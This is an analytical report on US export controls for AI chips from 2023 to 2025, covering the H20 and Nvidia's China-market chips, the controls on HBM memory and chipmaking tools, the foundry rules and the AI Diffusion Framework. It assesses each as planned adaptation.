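| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Result for China under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | Irrelevant above 4,800 | Licence required |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free: just under 2,400, and under 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Free: under 2,400, and just under 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Free: just under 1,600 |

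Neither formula includes how fast a chip reads its memory. The H20 reads its 96 gigabytes of memory at 4.0 terabytes per second. The H100, which the rule banned from China, reads its 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's datasheet.

Memory speed matters most when a developer runs a finished model (inference). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read that much, which limits it to 48 tokens per second for one user. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds, which limits it to 57. The H20's weak processor hardly matters here because the arithmetic for one token takes it less than half a millisecond.

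This 19 percent advantage is close to the more than 20 percent that Patel and colleagues gave for inference. It disappears when the operator serves many users at once, because one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them, while the arithmetic grows with every user. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. The calculation leaves out the memory that each user's conversation takes up. Including it would keep the H20 ahead up to a higher number of users.

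In training, by contrast, computing power usually limits speed, because the chip processes large amounts of text at once. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it would take almost seven H20s to match one, or about $80,000 worth at the price of around $12,000 that Wccftech reported. The seven H20s could exchange data quickly, because the rules no longer counted link speed and Nvidia could give the H20 links of 900 gigabytes per second, against 400 for the A800, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations*.

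BIS had written the thresholds with training in mind, and for training the H20 was far weaker than the H800 it replaced. But running models, known as inference, later became part of improving them. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from IFP, a Washington think tank that wanted the chip banned, argues that inference had once seemed secondary but had become central to training and to what deployed models can do.

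Officials already knew that fast memory was a sign of an AI chip. In the October 2023 rule, they told chip factories to investigate any order for a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but they left memory out of the thresholds for exporters. When BIS opened case-by-case review to some stronger chips in January 2026, it set a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*.

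### The case for calling it planned adaptation

The October 2023 revision has the best claim of any chip rule revision to be planned adaptation, which requires both a prior commitment to review and new evidence. In October 2022, BIS had invited comments on the scope of its chip controls, and Kendler had said that the agency regularly reviews its controls. BIS received 43 relevant comments, grouped them into 78 topics and answered them in the Federal Register. It also drew on intelligence, press reports, talks with allies and its own enforcement experience.

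BIS's work with its advisory committee on how to measure chips is a good example of learning. The 2022 rule had measured chips in operations per second without a settled definition of an operation, and several commenters complained that they could not calculate this reliably. BIS consulted its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, one of the bodies that give it advice from industry. They considered writing a practitioner's guide to the old formula but decided to replace the formula. Kendler credited the committee's "tremendous help" for the new definition of TPP, according to WTTL.

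BIS also loosened and corrected parts of the rule. It withdrew a national security control on certain computer technology after a commenter pointed out that it was probably a mistake, and it replaced a vague catch-all clause with nine named entries on the control list. These changes weren't needed to stop the A800 and the H800, which BIS could have done by listing only those two chips.

BIS had also considered how the rule would age. It excluded chips outside data centres so that ordinary gaming chips would not come under the controls as they improved, and the notification procedure was supposed to show officials what designers were doing near the thresholds. BIS also set questions for the next update. Three weeks after BIS had deleted its only limit on how fast chips could communicate, Kendler asked industry for ways to put hard limits on the number of chips in a network, since a developer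 could reach the capabilities that worried BIS by connecting many weaker chips.

That is a fair amount of planning and learning compared with the federal initiatives in McCray and colleagues' survey, most of which never changed a rule. The claim is weaker on prior commitment, because nobody had set a date for the review or said what it would measure. A commenter reminded BIS that the Export Control Reform Act requires ongoing evaluation of controls, but the provision concerns their effect on American technological leadership, so a rule could pass that evaluation without slowing China.

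The evidence is also hard to check. When BIS called the uncontrolled chips "nearly comparable" for training, it did not say how much longer training would take on A800s or H800s than on the original versions. The EPA, by contrast, has an outside committee check its evidence. As far as the record shows, BIS's committee helped define computing power but was not asked to judge whether the 2022 controls had worked.

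The notification procedure was the closest thing in the rule to a monitoring system, but it failed to cover the H20, Nvidia's main new product for China. The chip fell 32 points below the range in which BIS required notice, so officials learned about it from Nvidia and the press rather than through the procedure.

### Huawei's phone

At the end of August 2023, about seven weeks before BIS issued the rule, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting the country at the time. The 2022 controls had aimed to keep Chinese factories from making logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, so a 7-nanometre chip in a mass-market phone was an embarrassing surprise.

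The record gives little support for reading the October rules as a response to Huawei's phone. BIS did not mention the phone in its press release, and CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* describes the updates as reflecting the original intention of the 2022 rules. The 295-page chip rule also answered comments that BIS had received by the end of January and included a formula worked out with a committee, so officials must have done much of the work before August. The revised density and TPP thresholds would not have stopped a Chinese factory from making Huawei's processor, because they limit what Nvidia can sell to China.

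If the phone influenced the rules, it most likely affected the companion rule on chipmaking equipment, which BIS released the same day and which added several types of tool. It may also have led officials to hurry publication or to defend the package more firmly inside the government. No public document settles either point.

The phone did bear on Chinese chip production, which BIS had said it would watch. One commenter argued that the 2022 controls had helped Chinese suppliers. BIS replied that it had aimed the controls at items China could not make for itself, and that it would monitor Chinese production and adjust "as warranted". This was a signpost, though BIS did not call it one, and it had no trigger value. BIS also did not say whether better Chinese chips would lead it to tighten or loosen the controls. They could justify tighter controls on chipmaking tools, to stop the progress,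 or looser controls on American chips, since a ban achieves less once buyers have a substitute. Patel and colleagues reported in November that large Chinese cloud companies were already buying Huawei's 7-nanometre AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and placed its performance between the A100 and the H100.

### "At least annually" and "the very next day"

Raimondo made the clearest promise about timing on the October 16 press call, saying the administration planned to update the rules "at least annually" to keep pace with innovation and attempts at circumvention. Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023) likewise reported that officials expected updates every year, if not more often. BIS was less specific in the rule's preamble, where it promised to review the controls "on a regular basis". The part of the rule with a firm end date was a temporary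 licence to protect supply chains, which would run until the end of 2025.

The administration nearly kept to this schedule. In spring 2024 BIS issued clarifications that left the H20 uncontrolled, and the next major revision, mainly about memory and chipmaking tools, came in December 2024, less than two months after the anniversary of the October 2023 rules. A fixed interval also has a respectable precedent in the EPA's five-year reviews. But Raimondo promised updates, which are slightly different from reviews. Reviewers can leave a rule alone if they find it is working, but they first have to decide what "working" means. Officials could update the rules every year without deciding that.

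Raimondo went much further on December 2, 2023, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. She warned chip companies that if they designed a new product to get round a "cut line" and it still let China "do AI", she would restrict it "the very next day". *'We cannot let China get these chips'* (Martin, 2023) reports the remark and notes that Nvidia had by then designed its three new chips for China. Raimondo was also asking Congress for money, and complained that BIS's budget was $200 million, about the cost of a few fighter jets.

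Taken literally, this is the closest the chip rules came to a declared trigger in their first two years. It has a condition that officials could observe, a response and a deadline. BIS could have met the deadline by sending Nvidia another letter like the one of August 2022, and a test case already existed.

Nine days later Raimondo told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", since most of them would go to commercial uses. She said the government could not allow the export of the chips with the highest processing power, which would let China train frontier models. Cyprus Mail's *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China* (2023), which carried the interview, reports that she had spoken to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a week before, and that he had asked her to tell him the rules. On the day of the Reuters interview, she also told Bloomberg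 that her department was examining the three chips and that "we look at every spec of every new chip", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Looking Into Nvidia's AI Chips for China, Raimondo Says* (2023).

Tom's Hardware's *US Govt softens stance on Nvidia selling AI GPUs to China* described this as a retreat, and the call with Huang makes lobbying a possible explanation. A more charitable reading is that "do AI" had always meant training frontier models, and officials examined the H20 and found it too slow for that. On that reading the two statements are consistent, but the promise was much narrower than it sounded, and nobody outside the department could have known how narrow. If officials had given a TPP figure instead of saying "do AI", it would have been clear in advance whether the H20 was covered.

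Nvidia began taking orders for the H20 in February 2024 and sold it in China until the government required a licence in April 2025, sixteen months after the speech. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* estimates that in the meantime Nvidia, AMD and Intel legally shipped more than a million accelerators designed for the Chinese market to stay within the thresholds.

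## December 2024 and January 2025: memory, chipmaking tools and foundry checks

BIS's October 2023 thresholds covered how fast a chip computes but not how fast it reads its memory. On December 2, 2024, BIS imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool, according to its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, modified 14 existing entries and wrote two new foreign direct product rules. The stated aims were to slow China's development of advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry.

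### Why memory limits a chip that computes fast enough

HBM is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. Three companies dominate the market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reports that Huawei, whose Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's, bought its HBM from these firms, most notably Samsung. The memory control therefore limited what Huawei could build, adding to the earlier thresholds' limits on Nvidia's sales.

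A test of computing power alone doesn't capture the effect of memory speed. A processor that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800. If its memory delivers 2 terabytes per second, it has to perform 150 operations on every byte it reads to stay busy. Running a language model stored at 8 bits takes about two operations per byte for each user, so the operator needs about 75 simultaneous users to keep the processor busy. If the designer can only get memory a tenth as fast, the TPP is still 4,800, but the operator needs about 750 users, and each of them waits ten times as long for every word.

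BIS defined the new control, paragraph 3A090.c, by a measure called memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

A stack needs a licence if the result is greater than 2. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this figure. A stack that delivers 400 gigabytes per second from 100 square millimetres, for example, has a density of 4. A manufacturer could halve both the bandwidth and the area and sell twice as many stacks, but each would still have a density of 4. BIS therefore chose density over plain bandwidth, much as it had used performance density to cover large processors split into smaller ones.

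Officials would presume denial of licences for any company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, including its subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS made an exception for memory with a density below 3.3, mainly so that American and allied companies could keep using packaging plants they own in China. CSIS gives 3.3 as the threshold of the country-wide control, but in the rule it is only the ceiling for this exception. Officials told CSIS they meant to keep allowing HBM2, introduced in 2016, into China under strict checks on who would use it and for what.

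The control had a large gap because it didn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. BIS considered the existing controls on processors sufficient. A Chinese cloud company could still buy Nvidia's H20, which came with fast memory, while Huawei could not buy the same kind of memory separately. A rival chip designer probably has little use for memory already attached to another company's processor, so the control could still hurt Huawei. But if officials were worried about how much fast memory Chinese AI developers could use, they had left the easiest legal source open.

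### Chipmaking tools and the 33 exempt countries

BIS aimed the tool controls at methods Chinese factories had used to make do without the best machines. SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei by multipatterning, which uses several exposures on an older lithography machine to print one layer with finer features than a single exposure allows. CSIS reports that BIS chose many of the newly controlled tools to make this harder. Ray Wang, a Washington analyst (Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*), points out that the additions also included tools essential for making and packaging HBM, and that Chinese firms would struggle to replace HBM imports without them.

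Such controls achieve little if a Dutch or Japanese company can sell an equivalent machine. Under the two new foreign direct product rules, BIS therefore claimed jurisdiction over a foreign tool on the controlled lists if it contained even one chip made with American equipment. Modern chipmaking tools contain chips, and American equipment helps to make almost every chip in the world. In principle, as CSIS observes, the rules could cover every company's chipmaking tools, including those of Chinese companies.

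One rule covers the most advanced tools bound for any buyer in China or another embargoed country. The other covers a much longer list of tools, but only for organisations, initially 16, that BIS had marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List.

BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, Australia and most of the European Union, because, it said, their governments belong to the multilateral export control regimes and have the legal authority to control the tools themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt. The exemption depends on where a shipment starts, so Tokyo Electron could ship from Japan under Japanese rules but had to follow American rules when it shipped from Malaysia. American toolmakers had also expanded production in Malaysia and Singapore, and the new rules made it hard for them to argue that tools made there fell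 outside US jurisdiction.

Germany was exempt even though, as Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes, it had so far resisted aligning its controls with the American ones. The exemptions therefore did not simply reward past cooperation. Rhodium thought Washington might revoke Germany's exemption in a later rule if Berlin kept resisting.

A country outside the 33 can become exempt from the first of the two rules by putting the same tools on its own control list and applying the same licence review policy. Officials told CSIS that they saw this as an incentive for South Korea. Here BIS did specify a condition and a response in advance, and a country that meets the condition is exempt without a new regulation. But the condition concerns foreign law, so meeting it does not show whether SMIC is producing fewer advanced chips, which was the purpose of the controls.

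### Four months of delay

Much of the package had been drafted by the summer. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the administration had drafted rules on foreign exports of chipmaking equipment and planned to list about 120 Chinese companies. In November, Freifeld and Potkin reported in *US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* that officials had planned to release the rules in August and had since missed several tentative dates.

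Gregory Allen of CSIS described the bargaining in a podcast recorded on the day of the release (Schneider, in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*). He said officials had to satisfy several government departments, American industry and foreign governments, especially those of Japan and the Netherlands. The bargaining produced more than 200 pages that everyone could "agree" to, but left a full year between updates. Jordan Schneider, the host, replied that the United States could have applied its foreign direct product rules to Japanese and Dutch companies without their governments' consent, and blamed the administration's reluctance to use that power.

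The talks may have led the Netherlands to add a class of lithography equipment to its control list on September 9, 2024, during the delay. BIS records the addition in a footnote to a later rule. South Korea did less well because it got no exemption for its toolmakers. Allen thought the allowance for HBM2 took account of Samsung, which was struggling to sell its memory to Nvidia.

Schneider also inferred, from the text and the timing, that American toolmakers' fears of lasting damage to their business had influenced the rule. The strongest evidence is that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, stayed off the Entity List even though, according to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, it had a subsidiary about a year away from producing HBM. Patel also said CXMT was the biggest Chinese customer of the American toolmaker Applied Materials. BIS also created a licence exception that let suppliers sell older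 types of equipment to a listed factory after 45 days' notice, and made one factory eligible for it.

Successful lobbying would produce these outcomes, but they also fit BIS's stated aim of restricting advanced production without disrupting the wider chip trade. The list grew overall during the bargaining, from about 120 planned additions to 140.

### What Chinese buyers did in the meantime

The available figures on stockpiling are estimates that Allen and Patel gave from memory on the same podcast. Patel said China's share of the major toolmakers' sales had risen from about 30 percent to the high 40s since October 2022, peaking at 49 percent at some companies. Allen estimated that Chinese factories had bought three to five years' worth of equipment, and said the quarter when the share hit 49 percent included tools meant for use between 2025 and 2027. He added that the Dutch toolmaker ASML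 had reported that its Chinese customers were struggling to install machines as fast as they acquired them.

This is good evidence that Chinese factories bought ahead of their needs, but weaker evidence about the four months of delay, because the rise began two years earlier and the estimates don't show the last part of it separately. China's share would also rise if customers elsewhere bought less. Some of the purchases were for older generations of chips, which the rules still allowed.

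Patel did not estimate how much memory had been stockpiled, but he said China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales, most of which went into Huawei's processors. BIS then gave buyers more time by announcing the memory control 29 days before its compliance date of December 31. Schneider expected planes full of memory to fly to China over the holidays. Patel defended the delay because Samsung would have had trouble selling its older HBM elsewhere, as Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted it. A later teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C processor, reported by Notebookcheck, found older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. This is consistent with stockpiling, though a teardown cannot show when the memory was bought.

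Toolmakers publish their sales by region every quarter, so officials could have used China's share as a signpost and committed to issuing the pending rules at once if it passed, say, 40 percent. Without such a commitment, a longer negotiation gave Chinese factories more time to buy tools.

### A culmination or a late repair

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the package "the culmination of the Biden-Harris Administration's targeted approach", and Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, called it "proactive". *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the December rule as rounding out a framework that the administration had conceived and mostly developed. The direction of policy supports these descriptions, since the memory and tool controls both serve the same aim as the October 2022 rules, which was to deny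 China the means of making advanced chips.

The timing is evidence against reading the December 2024 package as the last stage of a plan. In October 2023, officials told factories to treat high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a warning sign, but Chinese designers could still buy it for another 14 months. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memo from a Washington consultancy, presents the package as a repair of gaps in the 2022 and 2023 rules. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes an "action-reaction dynamic" between the two countries over the whole period, which is also hard to reconcile with such a plan.

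The December package has a weaker claim to be planned adaptation than the October 2023 revision, when BIS had at least worked through the evidence it had asked for. In the preamble to the December rule, BIS wrote that it was still reviewing comments on the October 2023 rules and on its April 2024 corrections, and would respond in a later rule. It did have some new information, having found that Chinese companies kept buying tools made outside the United States, and supply-chain data had shown how widely chip factories use American equipment.

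The package's threshold for advanced DRAM needed correcting within weeks. The 2022 test for an advanced DRAM factory was a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Patel said CXMT had responded by relabelling its 17-nanometre process as 18.5. In December BIS replaced the label with physical measurements, counting DRAM as advanced if its memory cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

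BIS had taken these numbers from an industry roadmap, and they turned out to describe a theoretical model. Real chips of the 18-nanometre generation had larger cells and lower densities, so some factories that BIS meant to cover fell outside the definition. On January 16, BIS changed the limits to 0.0026 and 0.20 and added a third test based on the number of vertical connections through each die. BIS learned quickly and explained its mistake openly, but it would have avoided the mistake by checking the figures against chips already on the market.

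The November 2024 presidential election may well explain the package's release date, December 2. Officials had 49 days left in office and, after months of missed deadlines, faced one they couldn't move. The election can't explain the package's contents, because officials had drafted it and planned an August release before the vote. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, count four far-reaching updates in the administration's final months. "Culmination" fairly describes where the policy had been heading, but it wrongly suggests that officials were following a schedule.

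### From one Huawei processor to a presumption about every advanced chip

The next change began when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart one of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found an Ascend 910B chip made by TSMC (Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024)). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms to sell, and the United States had barred it in 2020 from making chips for Huawei.

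TSMC told the Commerce Department about the discovery. It also stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered chips identical to the one in Huawei's processor, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024). Freifeld and Potkin could not determine how the chip had reached Huawei. Notebookcheck later reported that Huawei had used a shell company to obtain enough dies for nearly three million Ascend processors.

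The Commerce Department responded with an is-informed letter ordering TSMC to stop shipping Chinese customers chips of 7 nanometres or below for AI accelerators or graphics processors. The order applied from November 11, 20 days after Bloomberg's report. As with Nvidia in 2022, a published rule followed the private letter. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) took effect on January 16, with compliance required from January 31.

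Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, had difficulty obeying the earlier rules. A chip's TPP depends on how its designer intends it to work, and a foundry may have to rely on the customer's account of that. BIS noted that contracts can forbid a foundry to examine the design file, and that even an engineer who has the file may struggle to judge the chip's performance. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company package several of them into one powerful chip. The warning sign from October 2023, a design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, did not cover some restricted chips, because a chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the thresholds.

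BIS therefore reversed the assumption. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption in three ways.

- A trusted designer attests that the chip is below the performance thresholds. BIS listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. It also accepted most other designers based in Taiwan or allied countries, provided that the foundry sent BIS quarterly reports on them, although that category was due to narrow in April 2026.
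- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors per package. To estimate the count, a foundry can multiply the area of each die by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. If the process fits 90 million, a die of 300 square millimetres counts as 27 billion transistors and passes. Two dies of 200 square millimetres in one package count as 36 billion and fail, although each would pass alone. A Chinese designer can still have smaller chips made at TSMC without a licence, but cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large chip into several dies. The estimate may be well above the true number, so a foundry with a borderline case can count from the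 design file instead.

BIS presented these changes as an answer to public requests for clearer guidance, and its explanation did not name Huawei or TSMC. It said it had concluded "over the past year" that the existing checks were inadequate. That is plausible, because the 2023 warning sign shows that officials were thinking about deceived foundries before TechInsights opened the processor. The discovery probably made the problem more urgent and showed that the danger was, in BIS's words, "not hypothetical". The record doesn't show whether BIS would have issued a rule without it.

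### A limit with future values

BIS also wrote later versions of the transistor limit into the rule. They apply only to packages without HBM.

| Year of export | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Not specified |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The drafters probably meant the 35 billion limit to continue through 2028, but the text gives it only for exports "completed in 2027". Read literally, the text returns the limit to 30 billion for 2028. Under the preamble, foundries are to presume that a chip is controlled if its package exceeds the limit, but one paragraph of the control-list entry applies the presumption to packages below it. The entry's table of licence requirements was also wrong, and BIS (2025) corrected it a month later.

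BIS did not explain the increases. It probably made them because ordinary processors gain transistors with every generation, so a fixed limit would gradually cover the chips in phones and laptops. The limit stayed at 30 billion transistors for packages with HBM, which fits this explanation because fast memory suggests an AI chip however the rest of the market develops.

The 2022 and 2023 thresholds had no scheduled future values, so this schedule showed more foresight. Exporters could see the limit two years ahead, and it would change without any action by officials or lobbyists. It still falls short of adaptive policy because only the date triggers a change. The schedule assumes that ordinary chips will need about five billion more transistors every two years, and BIS did not say what it would do if that proved wrong. BIS could have made the limit respond to evidence by tying it, for instance,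 to the largest phone processor on sale.

BIS issued the foundry rule 86 days after Bloomberg's report. The December package came out about four months late. BIS was working on both that autumn, so its general competence can't explain the difference. TSMC had reported the problem itself and had already cut off the customer. BIS could act on its own authority, and most of the lost business belonged to TSMC and its Chinese customers. The tool controls, by contrast, depended on cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands and threatened American companies that earned close to half their revenue in China.

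## The AI Diffusion Framework and its withdrawal, January 2025 to November 2026

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any other country. In its earlier chip rules, BIS had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from China and a few dozen other countries. The framework was mainly aimed at large numbers of chips in any country, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so its main requirements never applied in practice.

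The framework still bears on whether the chip rules were adaptive, because it contained more provisions for future changes than any earlier chip rule. These included limits that rose each quarter and a control on AI models that would narrow automatically as freely available models improved.

### A worldwide licence and who could avoid it

The requirement covered data-centre chips that met the thresholds in paragraph 3A090.a, the higher of the two sets from October 2023. Nvidia's H20 fell below these thresholds, so the framework did not affect it. Gaming cards also needed no new licence outside the embargoed countries, even if their TPP exceeded 4,800, because BIS extended an existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

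BIS sorted destinations into three groups, which lawyers and journalists soon called tiers.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | No licence, if the buyer certifies how it will use the chips and that it will not pass them on | No licence, if the storage site meets security conditions |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial, as before | Presumption of denial |
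| All other countries | No licence for small orders; licences up to a national cap; more for approved data-centre operators | Presumption of denial, except for companies from the first group that meet the security conditions |

The partners were Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. BIS chose them because their governments had acted to prevent diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. The list left out Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the other 17 EU members, including Poland.

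Whether a buyer needed a licence depended on its nationality as well as its location. The exception for partner countries applied only if the buyer and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in a partner country, so a Polish company would have needed a licence for its data centre in Germany.

The AI Diffusion Rule did not change the export rules for China and the other embargoed countries. Exporters could still apply for licenses, with a presumption of denial. Some summaries overstate the rule's effect on China. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes a prohibition on any export of advanced chips to the embargoed countries.

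### What the limits allowed, in chips

BIS expressed every limit as the combined TPP of all the chips a buyer or country could receive. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so dividing a limit by that number gives the equivalent number of H100s.

| Limit for countries in the middle group | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National cap for 2025 to 2027 together | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
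| National cap after security assurances from the government | Up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

Newer chips would have used up the limits faster. Nvidia's B200 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so the national cap would have allowed about 21,900 B200s.

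Under the small-order exception, an exporter could ship without a licence if it sold directly to the final owner and obtained a certificate that the buyer was still under its yearly limit. BIS defined the owner as the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries. For orders above the limit, BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country's licences added up to the national cap, and would then refuse the rest.

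The national cap, widely reported in the press as 50,000 chips per country, covered only some of the chips a country could hold. It did not apply to approved operators, and small orders apparently did not count towards it either, because BIS counted only licensed chips. Several approved operators could work in the same country. Three could together have held the equivalent of about 960,000 H100s there in 2027, in addition to the chips under the national cap.

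BIS offered two forms of approval. A national validated end user could come from any country outside the embargoed group, but it needed a separate approval for each country where it operated and faced the quarterly limits in the table. A universal validated end user had to come from the United States or a partner country, and needed only one approval to cover every country outside the embargoed group. It could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the first group of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

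Under these limits, an American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have placed at most 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could have been outside the partner countries, with no more than 70,000 in, say, the United Arab Emirates.

Approved operators had to report their stock of chips to BIS twice a year, and those with the national form of approval also had to report their customers. All of them had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in the embargoed countries. An operator in the Gulf that relied on Huawei's chips therefore could not have large numbers of Nvidia's.

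### Limits that rose with the calendar

The limit for a national operator was to grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. BIS said it had studied the size of the clusters needed to train the largest models and set the limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind that size. Its stated purpose was to let these operators build any model except the most advanced.

The schedule therefore contained a forecast. If each limit trailed the leading clusters by a year, then the early 2026 limit of about 120,000 H100s was roughly the size BIS thought those clusters were in early 2025. By the same reasoning, it expected them to have about 320,000 in early 2026. The starting point was reasonable, because Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s running in Memphis by September 2024, a little over a year before the limit reached that figure in the last quarter of 2025.

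If American developers had built training clusters faster than BIS expected, approved operators would have fallen more than a year behind, and the rule would have been stricter than its purpose required. If building had slowed, the operators could have caught up with the frontier while staying within their limits. BIS could have avoided both errors by using the size of the largest training cluster as a signpost and setting the limit at the largest cluster's size 12 months earlier. That would have required an agreed way to measure other companies' clusters, which may be why the drafters tied the limits to dates instead.

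The national cap was a single fixed total for three years, so it would have tightened relative to the leading clusters as they grew.

For later years, BIS committed to reviewing the limits annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. For the national caps, it put this commitment in the binding regulation as well as the preamble. Together with the twice-yearly reports and a public running total of each country's licensed chips, the annual review came close to planned adaptation. But BIS did not say what findings would lead it to raise or lower a limit, and the rule did not last until the first review.

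### The exemption that moved with open models

BIS also used the framework to control AI models for the first time. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Under a new control-list entry, 4E091, BIS required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published them.

The entry shows how to count the operations for a simple model. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each piece of data, so:

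training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of pieces of data

For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold at the time.

The framework exempted open models of any size. BIS reasoned that nobody has a reason to steal a closed model if they can download a stronger open one, so it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model. This exemption was the part of the framework that adjusted itself, because its limit would rise as open models improved.

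The signpost was the capability of the most advanced open model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. To compare it with a closed model, someone had to work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model by the most efficient published methods. The trigger was this number rising above the number of operations used to train a given closed model. The response was that entry 4E091 no longer covered the closed model, so its owner could export it without a licence under that entry. BIS did not have to amend the regulation or make a new policy decision.

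Suppose matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, while one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ would need a licence. If a developer then published a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the second closed model would become exempt too. BIS also wrote that C should not fall when researchers found cheaper training methods, so that a company whose model was exempt would not suddenly need a licence.

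This provision comes closer to textbook adaptive policy than any other chip rule up to that point. It dealt with a real uncertainty, how fast open models would improve, and followed from a stated reason for the control.

However, the exemption would have worked badly because it measured capability in operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published an open model called V3 less than three weeks before the framework took effect. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by BIS's formula. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the computation. Open models could thus improve a great deal while C stayed far below 10²⁶, and the exemption had no effect below that number because the control began there.

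If an open model trained with only 5 × 10²⁴ operations equalled a closed one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, and its developer published the method, the closed model would still need a licence under the text of the entry. By BIS's reasoning it should be exempt, since anyone could download its equal. Conversely, a closed model trained with fewer than C operations could be exempt despite being stronger than any open one, because, as BIS noted, closed developers had private methods that got more capability out of the same computation.

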